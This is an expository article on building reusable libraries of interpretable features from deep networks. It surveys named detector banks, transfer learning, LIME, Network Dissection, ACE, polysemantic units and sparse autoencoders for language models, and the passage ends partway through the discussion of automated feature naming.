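# Reusable Libraries of High-Level Features from Deep Networks

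## What a feature library is and what it is meant to do

A feature library is a fixed, documented set of measurements that a computer takes from pictures, text or other data, meant to be reused for tasks its makers did not have in mind. Each measurement, called a feature, is a number that is high when the input has some property. Recent proposals take the features from deep networks, which are programs with many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from many examples. A network trained on photographs turns pixels, layer by layer, into numbers, some of which are high when the photograph shows something people can name, such as a car. The idea is to extract and name such features once, then reuse them for other tasks.

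Cars are a good first example because counting them can help estimate how busy a road is, how full a parking lot is and, less obviously, how much nearby residents earn.

To measure traffic, Chen, Grimstead and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Vehicle and Pedestrian Activity from Town and City Traffic Cameras*, ran a car detector on images from about 800 public cameras in UK towns and cities. Newcastle University had already trained the detector on 10,000 camera images from North East England. Its counts had a correlation as high as 0.96 with those of number-plate cameras, but that check took place in the region the training images came from. Rodríguez González, Yépez-Rincón and colleagues (2026), in *UAV Remote Sensing and Deep Learning for Automatic Car Detection*, flew drones over the stadium and faculty parking lots of a Mexican university and counted 4,591 vehicles with a detector from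 a commercial mapping package. They did not retrain the detector or label local images by hand to measure its errors, so they relied on spot checks, consistency checks and the package's published accuracy to support the total.

The income case is the most surprising. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, found 22 million cars in 50 million street images from 200 US cities and sorted them into 2,657 categories by make, model and year. They then fitted a linear model to predict an area's household income from its mix of cars. In 165 cities not used to fit the model, its estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with census survey figures.

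Each of the three teams used a different detector. Gebru and colleagues located their cars with an older technique, the deformable part model, and used a deep network only to sort them. The jobs also need different information from a "car" feature. Chen and colleagues filtered out parked cars, which a parking survey has to count, and the income model required the kind of car as well as the number. Reuse did occur within the street-image work. Gebru and colleagues used the same car data to estimate race, education and voting, and *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), also built on 50 million images of 200 cities, adds crime rates and pollution levels.

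### Basic terms

A concept is a property that people can state in words, such as "contains a car". A feature is interpretable when its value tracks the presence of one concept. For example, its value might rise when a car is in the picture and stay low otherwise. A feature can also rise for both cars and cats' faces, but then a person cannot tell from a high value which of the two is in the picture. A detector is a feature that responds to one kind of object, part or texture.

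An activation is the value that a unit inside a network takes on a given input. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds them up with a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero. For a whole layer this reads

Y_k = max(0, W_k Y_(k−1) + B_k),

where Y_k is the list of activations in layer k, and training sets the weights W_k and the constants B_k. If a unit gives 7.3 on a photograph of a street and 0 on a photograph of a beach, those are its activations on the two photographs. The unit need not have a name, and most do not.

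Transfer means using what a network learned on one task to do another. In *Learning and Transferring Mid-Level Image Representations using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Oquab, Bottou and colleagues started with a network trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. A network already trained on a large general dataset before being put to a new use is called a pretrained model. The researchers removed its last layer, which produced the 1,000 class scores, and kept the rest fixed. The top remaining layer produced 4,096 numbers, called frozen features because later training could not change how the network computed them. The researchers then trained two new layers on these features using Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with more cluttered pictures and broader labels such as "dog". An identical network trained only on Pascal VOC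 did nearly 8% worse.

A probe is a simpler thing to put on top of frozen features. It is usually a single linear formula,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

in which the x's are the features and training sets only the w's and b. A probe for "sailing scene", for instance, would learn a large positive weight on a feature that detects sailboats. If the features are interpretable, a person can see which properties push the score up or down.

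### Why people want one

Experts have long built features by hand. Shi and colleagues (2008) used climate science and extensive data exploration to design three features for detecting clouds in Arctic satellite images. These three were enough for a standard statistical classifier to identify clouds with high accuracy. A person can inspect such a model, but its features don't help with tasks involving pneumonia or parking, so experts in each new field have to start again.

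Readability is most clearly useful when a model is wrong. Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that let anyone plot how each input affected the prediction. The plots showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that they survived more often than other patients. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit first, and without correction it would have given asthmatic patients lower priority. Because the input had a name and a visible effect, the researchers could catch the error and fix it.

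A library is attractive because trained networks might supply readable features that need to be built only once and can then be used in many fields. But a network can also save experts' time by going straight from raw data to the answer. Suel, Polak and colleagues (2019) did this in *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery*, predicting income, education, unemployment, health and crime from street images without named features in between. Anyone who wants a library therefore has to show that it gives something the direct route does not, either readable models or good results from few labelled examples.

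### Banks of named detectors

Libraries of this sort existed before deep networks took over computer vision. One of the largest was LSCOM, the Large-Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia, a lexicon of things that can appear in television news video. Kennedy and Hauptmann published its definitions and annotations in 2006. Each entry has a number, a name and a short definition; entry 001, "Exiting_Car", covers a car coming out of a place such as a highway or a parking lot. According to Chang (2007), analysts, librarians and researchers chose concepts that were useful, detectable and observable. Chang counts 834 defined concepts, 449 annotated concepts and 33 million human judgments behind the labels. The annotators looked at one still image from each of 61,901 short stretches of video.

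Columbia University trained detectors for 374 of the annotated concepts and released them for others to use as inputs. About 75 other concepts had too few positive examples to train on. When researchers applied the 374 news detectors to documentary film in 2008, they retrained 36 of them on new labels, because detectors trained on one kind of video tend to do worse on another. A bank like this still required much of the old work, but as labelling.

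In *Object Bank* (2010), Li, Su and colleagues applied the idea to photographs, with the stated aim of using the same set of detectors for every image and every task. They ranked objects by how often they appeared in several large image collections, took the 1,000 most frequent in each, and kept the 200 that the lists had in common. Each detector needed 100 to 200 training pictures with a box drawn around the object. To describe a new picture, they ran every detector over it at 12 sizes, laid grids of 1, 4 and 16 cells over each result, and recorded the strongest response in each cell, which gave 252 numbers per detector. The full description in their experiments had 44,604 numbers, which corresponds to 177 detectors rather than 200.

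A plain linear classifier using these numbers recognised scenes from eight sporting events with 76.3% accuracy, against 73.4% for the best earlier method. On 67 kinds of indoor scene, it reached 37.6% against 26%. On 15 mostly simpler scenes, it was about as accurate as the best earlier method. The gain was largest for scenes such as living rooms and bedrooms, which have similar overall texture but different furniture.

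The classifier also stayed readable. Li and colleagues chose its weights β by minimising

average error + λ (‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + … ),

where β₁ holds all the weights that belong to the first object, β₂ those of the second, and so on, and λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The second term puts a charge on every object in use, so an object that contributes little drops out completely. For sailing scenes, "sailboat", "boat" and "sky" kept very high weights. Li and colleagues could throw away three quarters of the numbers, down to 45 objects or fewer, and lose less than 3% in accuracy.

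In a side experiment that deserved more attention than they gave it, they replaced the detectors' output with the true, human-entered object labels on a nine-class scene dataset, and the classifier reached 90% accuracy. Even with perfect detection, that list of objects was not enough for the classifier to identify the scene in one picture in ten.

Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon published a similar method in the same year. Their "classemes" were the outputs of many weakly trained object classifiers, each applied to the whole image. Li and colleagues tested both methods on 256 object classes and reported accuracies of 39% for Object Bank and 36% for classemes. They attributed the difference to Object Bank recording where each object was in the picture.

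### DeCAF and the loss of names

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took up this concept-bank approach but did not choose a named concept for each feature to represent. They trained a network on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, froze it, and used the activations of its late layers directly as features for other tasks.

With 30 training pictures per class, a linear classifier on DeCAF's sixth layer reached 86.9% on Caltech-101, a standard set of object classes. The best earlier method, which combined five hand-built features, reached 84.3%. With one training picture per class, the DeCAF classifier got 33.0%. Scenes were a harder test because the network had learned only objects, but on 397 kinds of scene it scored 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier method. Depth mattered a great deal, since with the same simple classifier the fifth layer scored 63% on Caltech-101 and the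 sixth scored 84%.

Donahue and colleagues also tried the network with random weights and found it about as good as traditional hand-designed features, so DeCAF's advantage over those features came from training. They acknowledge that some of this advantage came from the large number of labelled ImageNet pictures, which the older methods had not used. They compared DeCAF with hand-built features on both Caltech-101 and the scene set, and with an earlier two-layer network on Caltech-101, but did not compare it with a bank of named detectors on either. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy, if any, a detector bank loses because its features have names.

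The new features were more convenient because users could download one network instead of training detectors and agreeing on a list of objects. But people could no longer easily interpret the resulting classifiers. A person can learn something about sailing scenes from a large weight on "sailboat", but not from a large weight on the 1,871st activation of layer six. Later work has tried to give the features readable names again by matching units or superpixels (small connected regions of similar pixels) to concepts, or by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

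Researchers never stopped using named features in applied work. *Fine-grained evaluation of neighborhood quality in China using street view images*, for example, uses a ready-made type of network to assign every pixel of a street photograph to a category, then describes neighbourhoods based on the results.

### Two questions

*Urban visual intelligence* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came close to directly testing whether one set of readable features can serve many tasks, and its features served some tasks well and others much less well. The study ran one such pixel-labelling network over 27 million street images from seven US metropolitan areas and kept 12 named features, including the shares of each image taken up by vehicles, trees and sky. It used these same features to estimate 18 neighbourhood statistics, fitting new weights for each. The features accounted for up to 87% of the variation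 in how many people drive to work alone and up to 64% of the variation in violent crime. For cancer they accounted for at most 48%, and a few demographic facts, including age and race, predicted it better than the street features did.

The other question is whether such features can show people a real-world factor they had missed. Success on the first question does not guarantee success on this one, partly because of how people build libraries. Object Bank contains the objects that people label most often, and LSCOM contains what a committee thought useful and observable. A library like that can reveal that a familiar thing matters somewhere unexpected. For example, Gebru and colleagues found that a city with more sedans than pickup trucks on its streets had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic. But sedans and pickups were already on the list, and a factor without an entry cannot receive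 a weight under its own name.

A model can also predict well from stand-ins for the real causes. For example, it can predict household income from cars, which correlate with income but do not cause it, without containing anything about jobs, wages or inheritance. The more closely a stand-in tracks the real cause, the smaller the errors, and the less reason anyone has to suspect that something is missing. In the pneumonia case, the odd effect of asthma did prompt a second look. But the model's inputs did not include the extra care that asthma patients received, so people had to explain the effect from their knowledge of hospitals.

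Unnamed activations avoid the first difficulty because nobody chose them from a list, so one of them might respond to something that no one has thought to label. A person would still have to recognise what it responds to and check that this matters outside the data. Neither kind of feature can capture a factor that is missing from the data. For example, Chen and colleagues used cameras meant for monitoring congestion, so in some towns no images show the pedestrianised shopping streets.

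## Superpixels, object detectors and labelled units in image networks

Superpixels and car detectors are both standard examples of higher-level image features. A superpixel is a small connected patch of similar pixels in one picture. A program can usually compute it from colour and position, without a deep network. The patch has no meaning of its own, and may cover a car door, half a door, or a door and some of the road. A car detector, by contrast, is trained, and a high value from it is evidence of a car in any picture it is given.

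### Superpixels and LIME

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) described SLIC, one of the most widely used ways to make superpixels, in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. SLIC treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points by k-means clustering. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Nearby pixels with similar colours end up in the same patch. Newer methods use features from deep networks, which makes the patches follow objects better, according to *H-SPAM* (2026). Giraud and Clément (2024), in *Superpixel Segmentation*, argue that the problem is ill-posed, meaning it has no single right answer, because people also want the patches to be regular in shape and size but leave that requirement implicit.

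Superpixels matter here mainly because of LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For images, LIME cuts the picture into superpixels and makes many copies in which a random selection of them is greyed out. It describes each copy by a list z′ with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every grey one, and records the classifier's output f(z) for the copy. Then it fits a linear formula

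g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

by making the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as possible. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that are close to the original picture. A large positive weight means that the classifier's score tends to be higher when that superpixel is visible. Ribeiro's team tried this on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, which Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar". The superpixels with the largest weights showed the fretboard, so the mistake was at least an understandable one.

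They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME had only highlighted patches of background, so the students had to supply the word "snow" themselves.

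The weights also apply to only one picture, because the seventh superpixel of one photograph doesn't correspond to the seventh of another. This was a problem when Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to summarise a whole model. They could combine a word's weights across text documents, but for images they would have needed something comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, which they left for later. Superpixels also can't express a property of the whole picture. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, hiding patches won't reveal it.

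The explanation also depends on how the image is divided into regions. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) reports this for malaria images. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page, with new randomly altered copies each time, and compared the resulting rankings of the regions. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common superpixel method, 0.79 with SLIC, and 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text. A plain grid of 16 cells did best, at 0.98, and when they combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell as low as 0.62. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from having few regions, whatever they contain. The text boxes also exposed the classifier's reliance on identification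 codes printed on the pages, which superpixels often hid.

### Cutting out objects by name

Segmentation models, networks trained to outline objects, now produce better regions than superpixels. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's superpixels with regions from the segmentation model Segment Anything. When one region lies mostly inside another, the method treats it as part of the larger one, so a user can ask how much a whole car contributes to a prediction, and then how much its doors and windshield do. The regions still have no names, and LIME uses them just as it would use superpixels.

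A later version of the model, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture. It first estimates the probability that the concept is present anywhere in the picture, then multiplies this by a score for each candidate object. The training data include 4 million different phrases. On LVIS, a benchmark with a large set of object classes, the model reached an average precision of 48.8 without training on that benchmark, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. On a high-end chip, it processes a picture with more than 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds.

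This removes most of the labelling work behind collections like LSCOM and Object Bank. A user can now type 200 nouns and get 200 features, such as the number of matching objects or the share of the picture they cover. The user still has to think of the nouns, and the entries still need definitions. Carion and colleagues point out that "mouse" can mean an animal or a device, that people disagree about what counts as "large", and that a mirror may or may not include its frame.

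### Network Dissection

Networks also develop detectors they were not explicitly trained to have. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found and counted these detectors by comparing individual units with labelled parts of images. In the convolutional networks they studied, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a coarse grid of activations, called an activation map, that shows where the unit responds.

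Their labelled images came from Broden, a collection that they assembled from several existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
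3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose that in one image a unit's region covers 100 pixels, the region labelled "car" covers 60, and they overlap in 40. Together they cover 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 40/120, or about 0.33. The full method adds up the overlaps and the combined areas over all relevant images before dividing.

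A score of 0.33 would be excellent, since the cut-off for naming a unit is very low. With regions of 100 and 60 pixels, an overlap of 7 pixels would be enough. The cut-off is low partly because the threshold in step 2 is strict. A unit that is active at 0.5% of positions can't score much above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even if every active position lies on the concept. Changing the threshold can also change the name. Zhou's team describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both was the colour brown.

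People mostly agreed with the automatic labels in the later layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, human raters confirmed a written description for 194 of the 256 units. These were 114 object units, 23 texture units, 21 scene units, 16 part units, 12 colour units and 8 material units. When raters judged whether a phrase fitted what a unit responded to, they voted yes 91% of the time for phrases written by people and 71% of the time for the automatic labels. In the first layer, they voted yes for the automatic labels only 37% of the time.

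The number of detectors depended on the network's training task and architecture. Networks trained to recognise places developed a larger number of distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help identify it. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour. The deeper ResNet and DenseNet architectures produced the largest numbers of distinct detectors, and AlexNet produced the fewest. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units added many more, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 did not add significantly more.

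A unit's label can also become wrong when the network is trained further. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places. Only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. A feature library's documentation therefore has to specify the exact version of the network.

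### Rotating the axes

It might seem that any direction in a network's activations would reveal some concept if one looked at enough pictures. Zhou's team tested this by rotating the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted mix of all of them. With two units, one for cars and one for dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new features

(car + dog)/√2 and (car − dog)/√2.

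The two old values can be recovered exactly from the new ones. But the first new feature is high for both cars and dogs, and no simple name describes either new feature.

Randomly rotating the activations in AlexNet left 80% fewer distinct detectors. After the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy on places was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. Training had thus aligned many individual units with nameable concepts, though the network could do the task about as well without this. Adding batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, also sharply reduced the number of detectors, while raising accuracy slightly. Someone who picks the most accurate network may therefore get one with fewer readable units.

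### Whether the network uses its detectors

A unit could match airplanes and still play no part in the network's decisions. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using VGG-16, a larger network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used a threshold of 1% and took labels from a segmentation network instead of people. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

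They then removed units by setting their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. This is good evidence that the network relies on about 20 units, including those four, to recognise ski resorts.

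In a network studied by Bau and colleagues, one unit became an airplane detector although no training label mentioned airplanes. The network had learned to recognize scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", some of which contain no plane. The unit's IoU for airplanes was 0.09. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally, on ImageNet photographs the network had not seen in training.

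That accuracy is impressive for a unit that wasn't explicitly trained to detect airplanes, but poor for a library entry. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show an airplane, and that the unit errs equally often on photographs with and without one. It would then flag about 86 of the airplanes and about 1,430 other photographs, or roughly 17 false alarms for every airplane it finds.

### ACE: clustering segments by activation

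Network Dissection can only find concepts in its list of labels. Zhou's team mention "the corner of a room" as something it would miss, and it would also miss a concept that several units represent jointly. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues avoided both restrictions in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) with ACE, a method that combines superpixels and learned features.

ACE starts with about 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans. It segments each picture three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the normal input size, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer. ACE then clusters segments with similar activations and discards those far from their cluster's centre. If asphalt appears in nearly every picture, the asphalt segments will form a cluster, and ACE will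 discard a patch of grass that appears in only one picture.

The last step scores each cluster's importance to the classifier. It represents the cluster as a direction in the space of activations and shifts the activations of pictures of the class slightly in that direction. The score is the fraction of those pictures for which the shift increases the classifier's output for the class. For police vans, the top clusters included tyres and the police logo. ACE also found clusters of car wheels and windows, so activations can be used to pick out parts of a car without labelled examples of parts.

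Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters with 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the clusters. When asked to describe each one in a word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym.

For basketball pictures, the most important cluster ACE found was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. It found them without anyone having to suspect jerseys in advance. The researchers looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Jerseys are a useful cue in that dataset, but relying on them would mislead the classifier when a picture shows a ball lying in a garden.

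ACE analyzes one class at a time, so it may produce a separate wheel cluster for each kind of vehicle. To turn its output into a library, someone would have to merge the duplicates, name the clusters and specify how to score a new image against each one.

### A car detector and where it goes

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the mechanism more closely by reading the weights between units in InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet. They found a unit in a middle-to-late layer that detects cars. It receives strong positive input from earlier window-detecting units when they are active in the upper part of its field of view, and from wheel-detecting units when they are active in the lower part. These weights are stronger evidence than a set of matching pictures because they explain why the unit responds to cars.

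One layer has a clean car detector with known parts, which seems ideal for a library. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah's team call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

An invented example shows how later layers can still tell them apart. Suppose that unit A responds to long-snouted dogs and to cars, and unit B to short-snouted dogs and to cars, each with a value of 1. A later unit that computes

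max(0, A + B − 1)

gives 1 for a car and 0 for either kind of dog alone. The information about cars is intact, but it is only available from A and B together. A picture with both kinds of dog also gives 1, so the scheme fails when things that rarely occur together do so.

The same network contains a unit that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, the researchers generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common pattern. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

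These findings make a single unit an unreliable library entry, even when its best label is correct. If the cat-and-car unit were entered as "car", a survey of parked cars would also count cats. Network Dissection would not reveal this, because it keeps only the highest-scoring label for each unit. The entry would also miss some cars, because other units hold part of the information about them. A probe that gave the unit a large weight would seem easy to interpret, but it would rely partly on cats.

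How many units are mixed in this way depends on the network and the test. Olah and colleagues thought that most units, or at least most suitable combinations of units, were understandable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. It also allows that a network may use concepts people can't interpret. If so, some units may seem mixed only because nobody has a word for what they detect.

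### Vision transformers

Most of the work above is on convolutional networks, which start with small neighbourhoods of an image and combine them over successive layers. Many current image models are vision transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in their first layer, so there was no guarantee that they would progress from simple features to objects in the same way.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers have many colour units in early layers and mostly object, animal and plant units in later layers. They labelled units in four models, each with 12 layers of 768 units, using a method that doesn't need pictures with outlined objects. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture, and each unit gets the word that best fits the pictures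 that activate it most. In one model, 19 units in the first layer were labelled "green". The number of different concepts per layer roughly doubled from early to late layers.

Training also affected the concepts that units represented. In the late layers of CLIP itself, about a quarter of the labelled units stood for activities such as fishing, perhaps because captions often describe what people are doing. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow task generally reduced the number of concepts.

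Dorszewski and colleagues counted a unit as labelled if it scored above its layer's average. The average number of labelled units per layer was between 309 and 331 in each of the four models. Some units will always score above average, so this figure does not measure how many units are readable. They cite an earlier user study of the labelling method in which 20% to 30% of units had no simple label.

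A list of 20,000 words is much longer than Broden's, but it is still fixed and limited to single words. Instead of using a list, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw it, then uses the unit's activation on the image to guide the next proposal. The record of attempts can also show that a unit responds to several unrelated things, which a single best label would hide.

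A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts stays mixed however well it is labelled. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) tries to split such units in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The method assumes that if a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, different units in the layer below cause each response. For each of the inputs that activate the unit most, it multiplies the activations in the layer below by the unit's incoming weights to find which lower units contributed. It then clusters these contribution patterns and creates one subunit per cluster.

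The method then divides the original weights among the subunits. Suppose a unit has incoming weights (2, 3, 1). The first input matters only for dogs, the second only for violins, and the third equally for both. The dog subunit gets (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit gets (0, 3, 0.5). These add up to the original weights, so summing the subunits reproduces the unit's output before its activation function, and the network behaves exactly as before.

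The subunits averaged 65 on a measure of how similar a unit's top-activating inputs are to one another, compared with 36 for the original units, and classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Sparse autoencoders, which deal with mixed units by learning a new dictionary, scored between 19 and 57 on the same measure, and most lost some accuracy. When AI judges ranked the methods by how coherent the top inputs looked, DUNE came second to semi-NMF, an older matrix method that reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

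The subunits do not yet form a library. Bağcı and colleagues split each unit separately, so subunits of different units may stand for the same concept, and removing the duplicates would no longer exactly preserve the network's behaviour. Subunits also tend to have nonzero values, often weak or negative, on pictures unrelated to their concept. Anyone using one as a "dog" feature would still have to decide how high its value must be to indicate a dog.

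## Sparse autoencoders and the feature collections published for language models

DUNE starts from the network's own units and splits the mixed ones one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches all of a layer's activations together for directions that have a clear meaning. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, where units that respond to a single concept seem to be rare. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for each token. If the list has 4,096 numbers, it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mix of the activations, such as 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's.

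### More features than dimensions

The reason to look at directions is superposition, the idea that Olah's team put forward. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this. One network had to squeeze five features into two activations and then recover them:

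h = Wx,  x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Here x holds the five feature values, h holds the two activations, and x′ holds the recovered values. Each column of W is the direction for one feature.

When all five features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a false value of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this overlap "interference". A negative b pushes small false values below zero, and the max replaces them with zero.

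A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. If language models use this room, the activations x for a token are approximately a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

in which M is much larger than the number of dimensions and nearly all the f's are zero. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small networks trained on artificial data, and they warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. For a language model, the formula is an assumption that SAEs build in.

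### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the f's from the activations, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activations. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, these are

f = max(0, W_enc(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b.

The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Together they form the dictionary, and each direction is one entry. The value fᵢ is the feature that belongs to entry i. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b and c to minimise

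‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using entries. Training requires no labels. The entries are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the entries longer and the f's smaller.

An invented example with two dimensions and three entries shows what the charge does. Let the entries be

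d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart, and suppose that they stand for cars, taxes and French text. A token that is only about cars has the activations (2, 0). The decoder can produce these as 2d₁. It can also produce them as 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, because the three entries add up to zero. Both reconstructions are exact, but the charge is 2λ for cars alone and 5λ for the mixture that falsely includes taxes and French. The charge therefore favours the correct reading.

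The encoder has to compute this reading in one step. Suppose it multiplies the activations by each entry, with both constants at zero. For (2, 0) the products are 2, −1 and −1, and the max turns them into 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. The method depends on few concepts being present at once, because concepts that occur together can interfere. A token about both cars and taxes, each with strength 2, has activations of about (1, 1.73). The products are 1, 1 and −2, so the encoder picks the right two entries but gives each half its true strength. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel out and the encoder outputs only zeros.

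The sparsity penalty also makes active features smaller than they should be. For the token about cars, (2 − f₁)² + λf₁ is smallest at f₁ = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 training pushes the feature towards 1.8 instead of 2. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest f's for each token, a rule called top-k. This fixes the number of active entries, so with k = 1 the token about cars and taxes would lose one of its two concepts. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each entry its own learned threshold, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty depends on how many entries are active, not on how large they are, and the number of active entries can vary between tokens.

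Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead entries, which are never active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

To see how much that dictionary missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means setting all those activations to zero and 100% means leaving the model unchanged. Yet the predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The score was high because setting a whole layer to zero harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction does well by comparison.

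### How an entry gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without names, and nobody can read through millions of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual solution of having another language model write the names, and applied it to ordinary units. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, GPT-4 described all 307,200 units of GPT-2, an older model, but people still wrote better descriptions.

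In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and record where each SAE entry is active. For each entry, they show Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 short passages in which the entry is active, with the active tokens marked and their values listed. Llama writes a short description of what the passages have in common. For one entry, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and Llama described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million entries.

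A feature's description depends on which passages are used to write it. Using only the passages where the feature activates most strongly tends to give a precise description that doesn't fit the weaker cases. Sampling passages evenly from strong to weak activations can make the description too vague to be useful.

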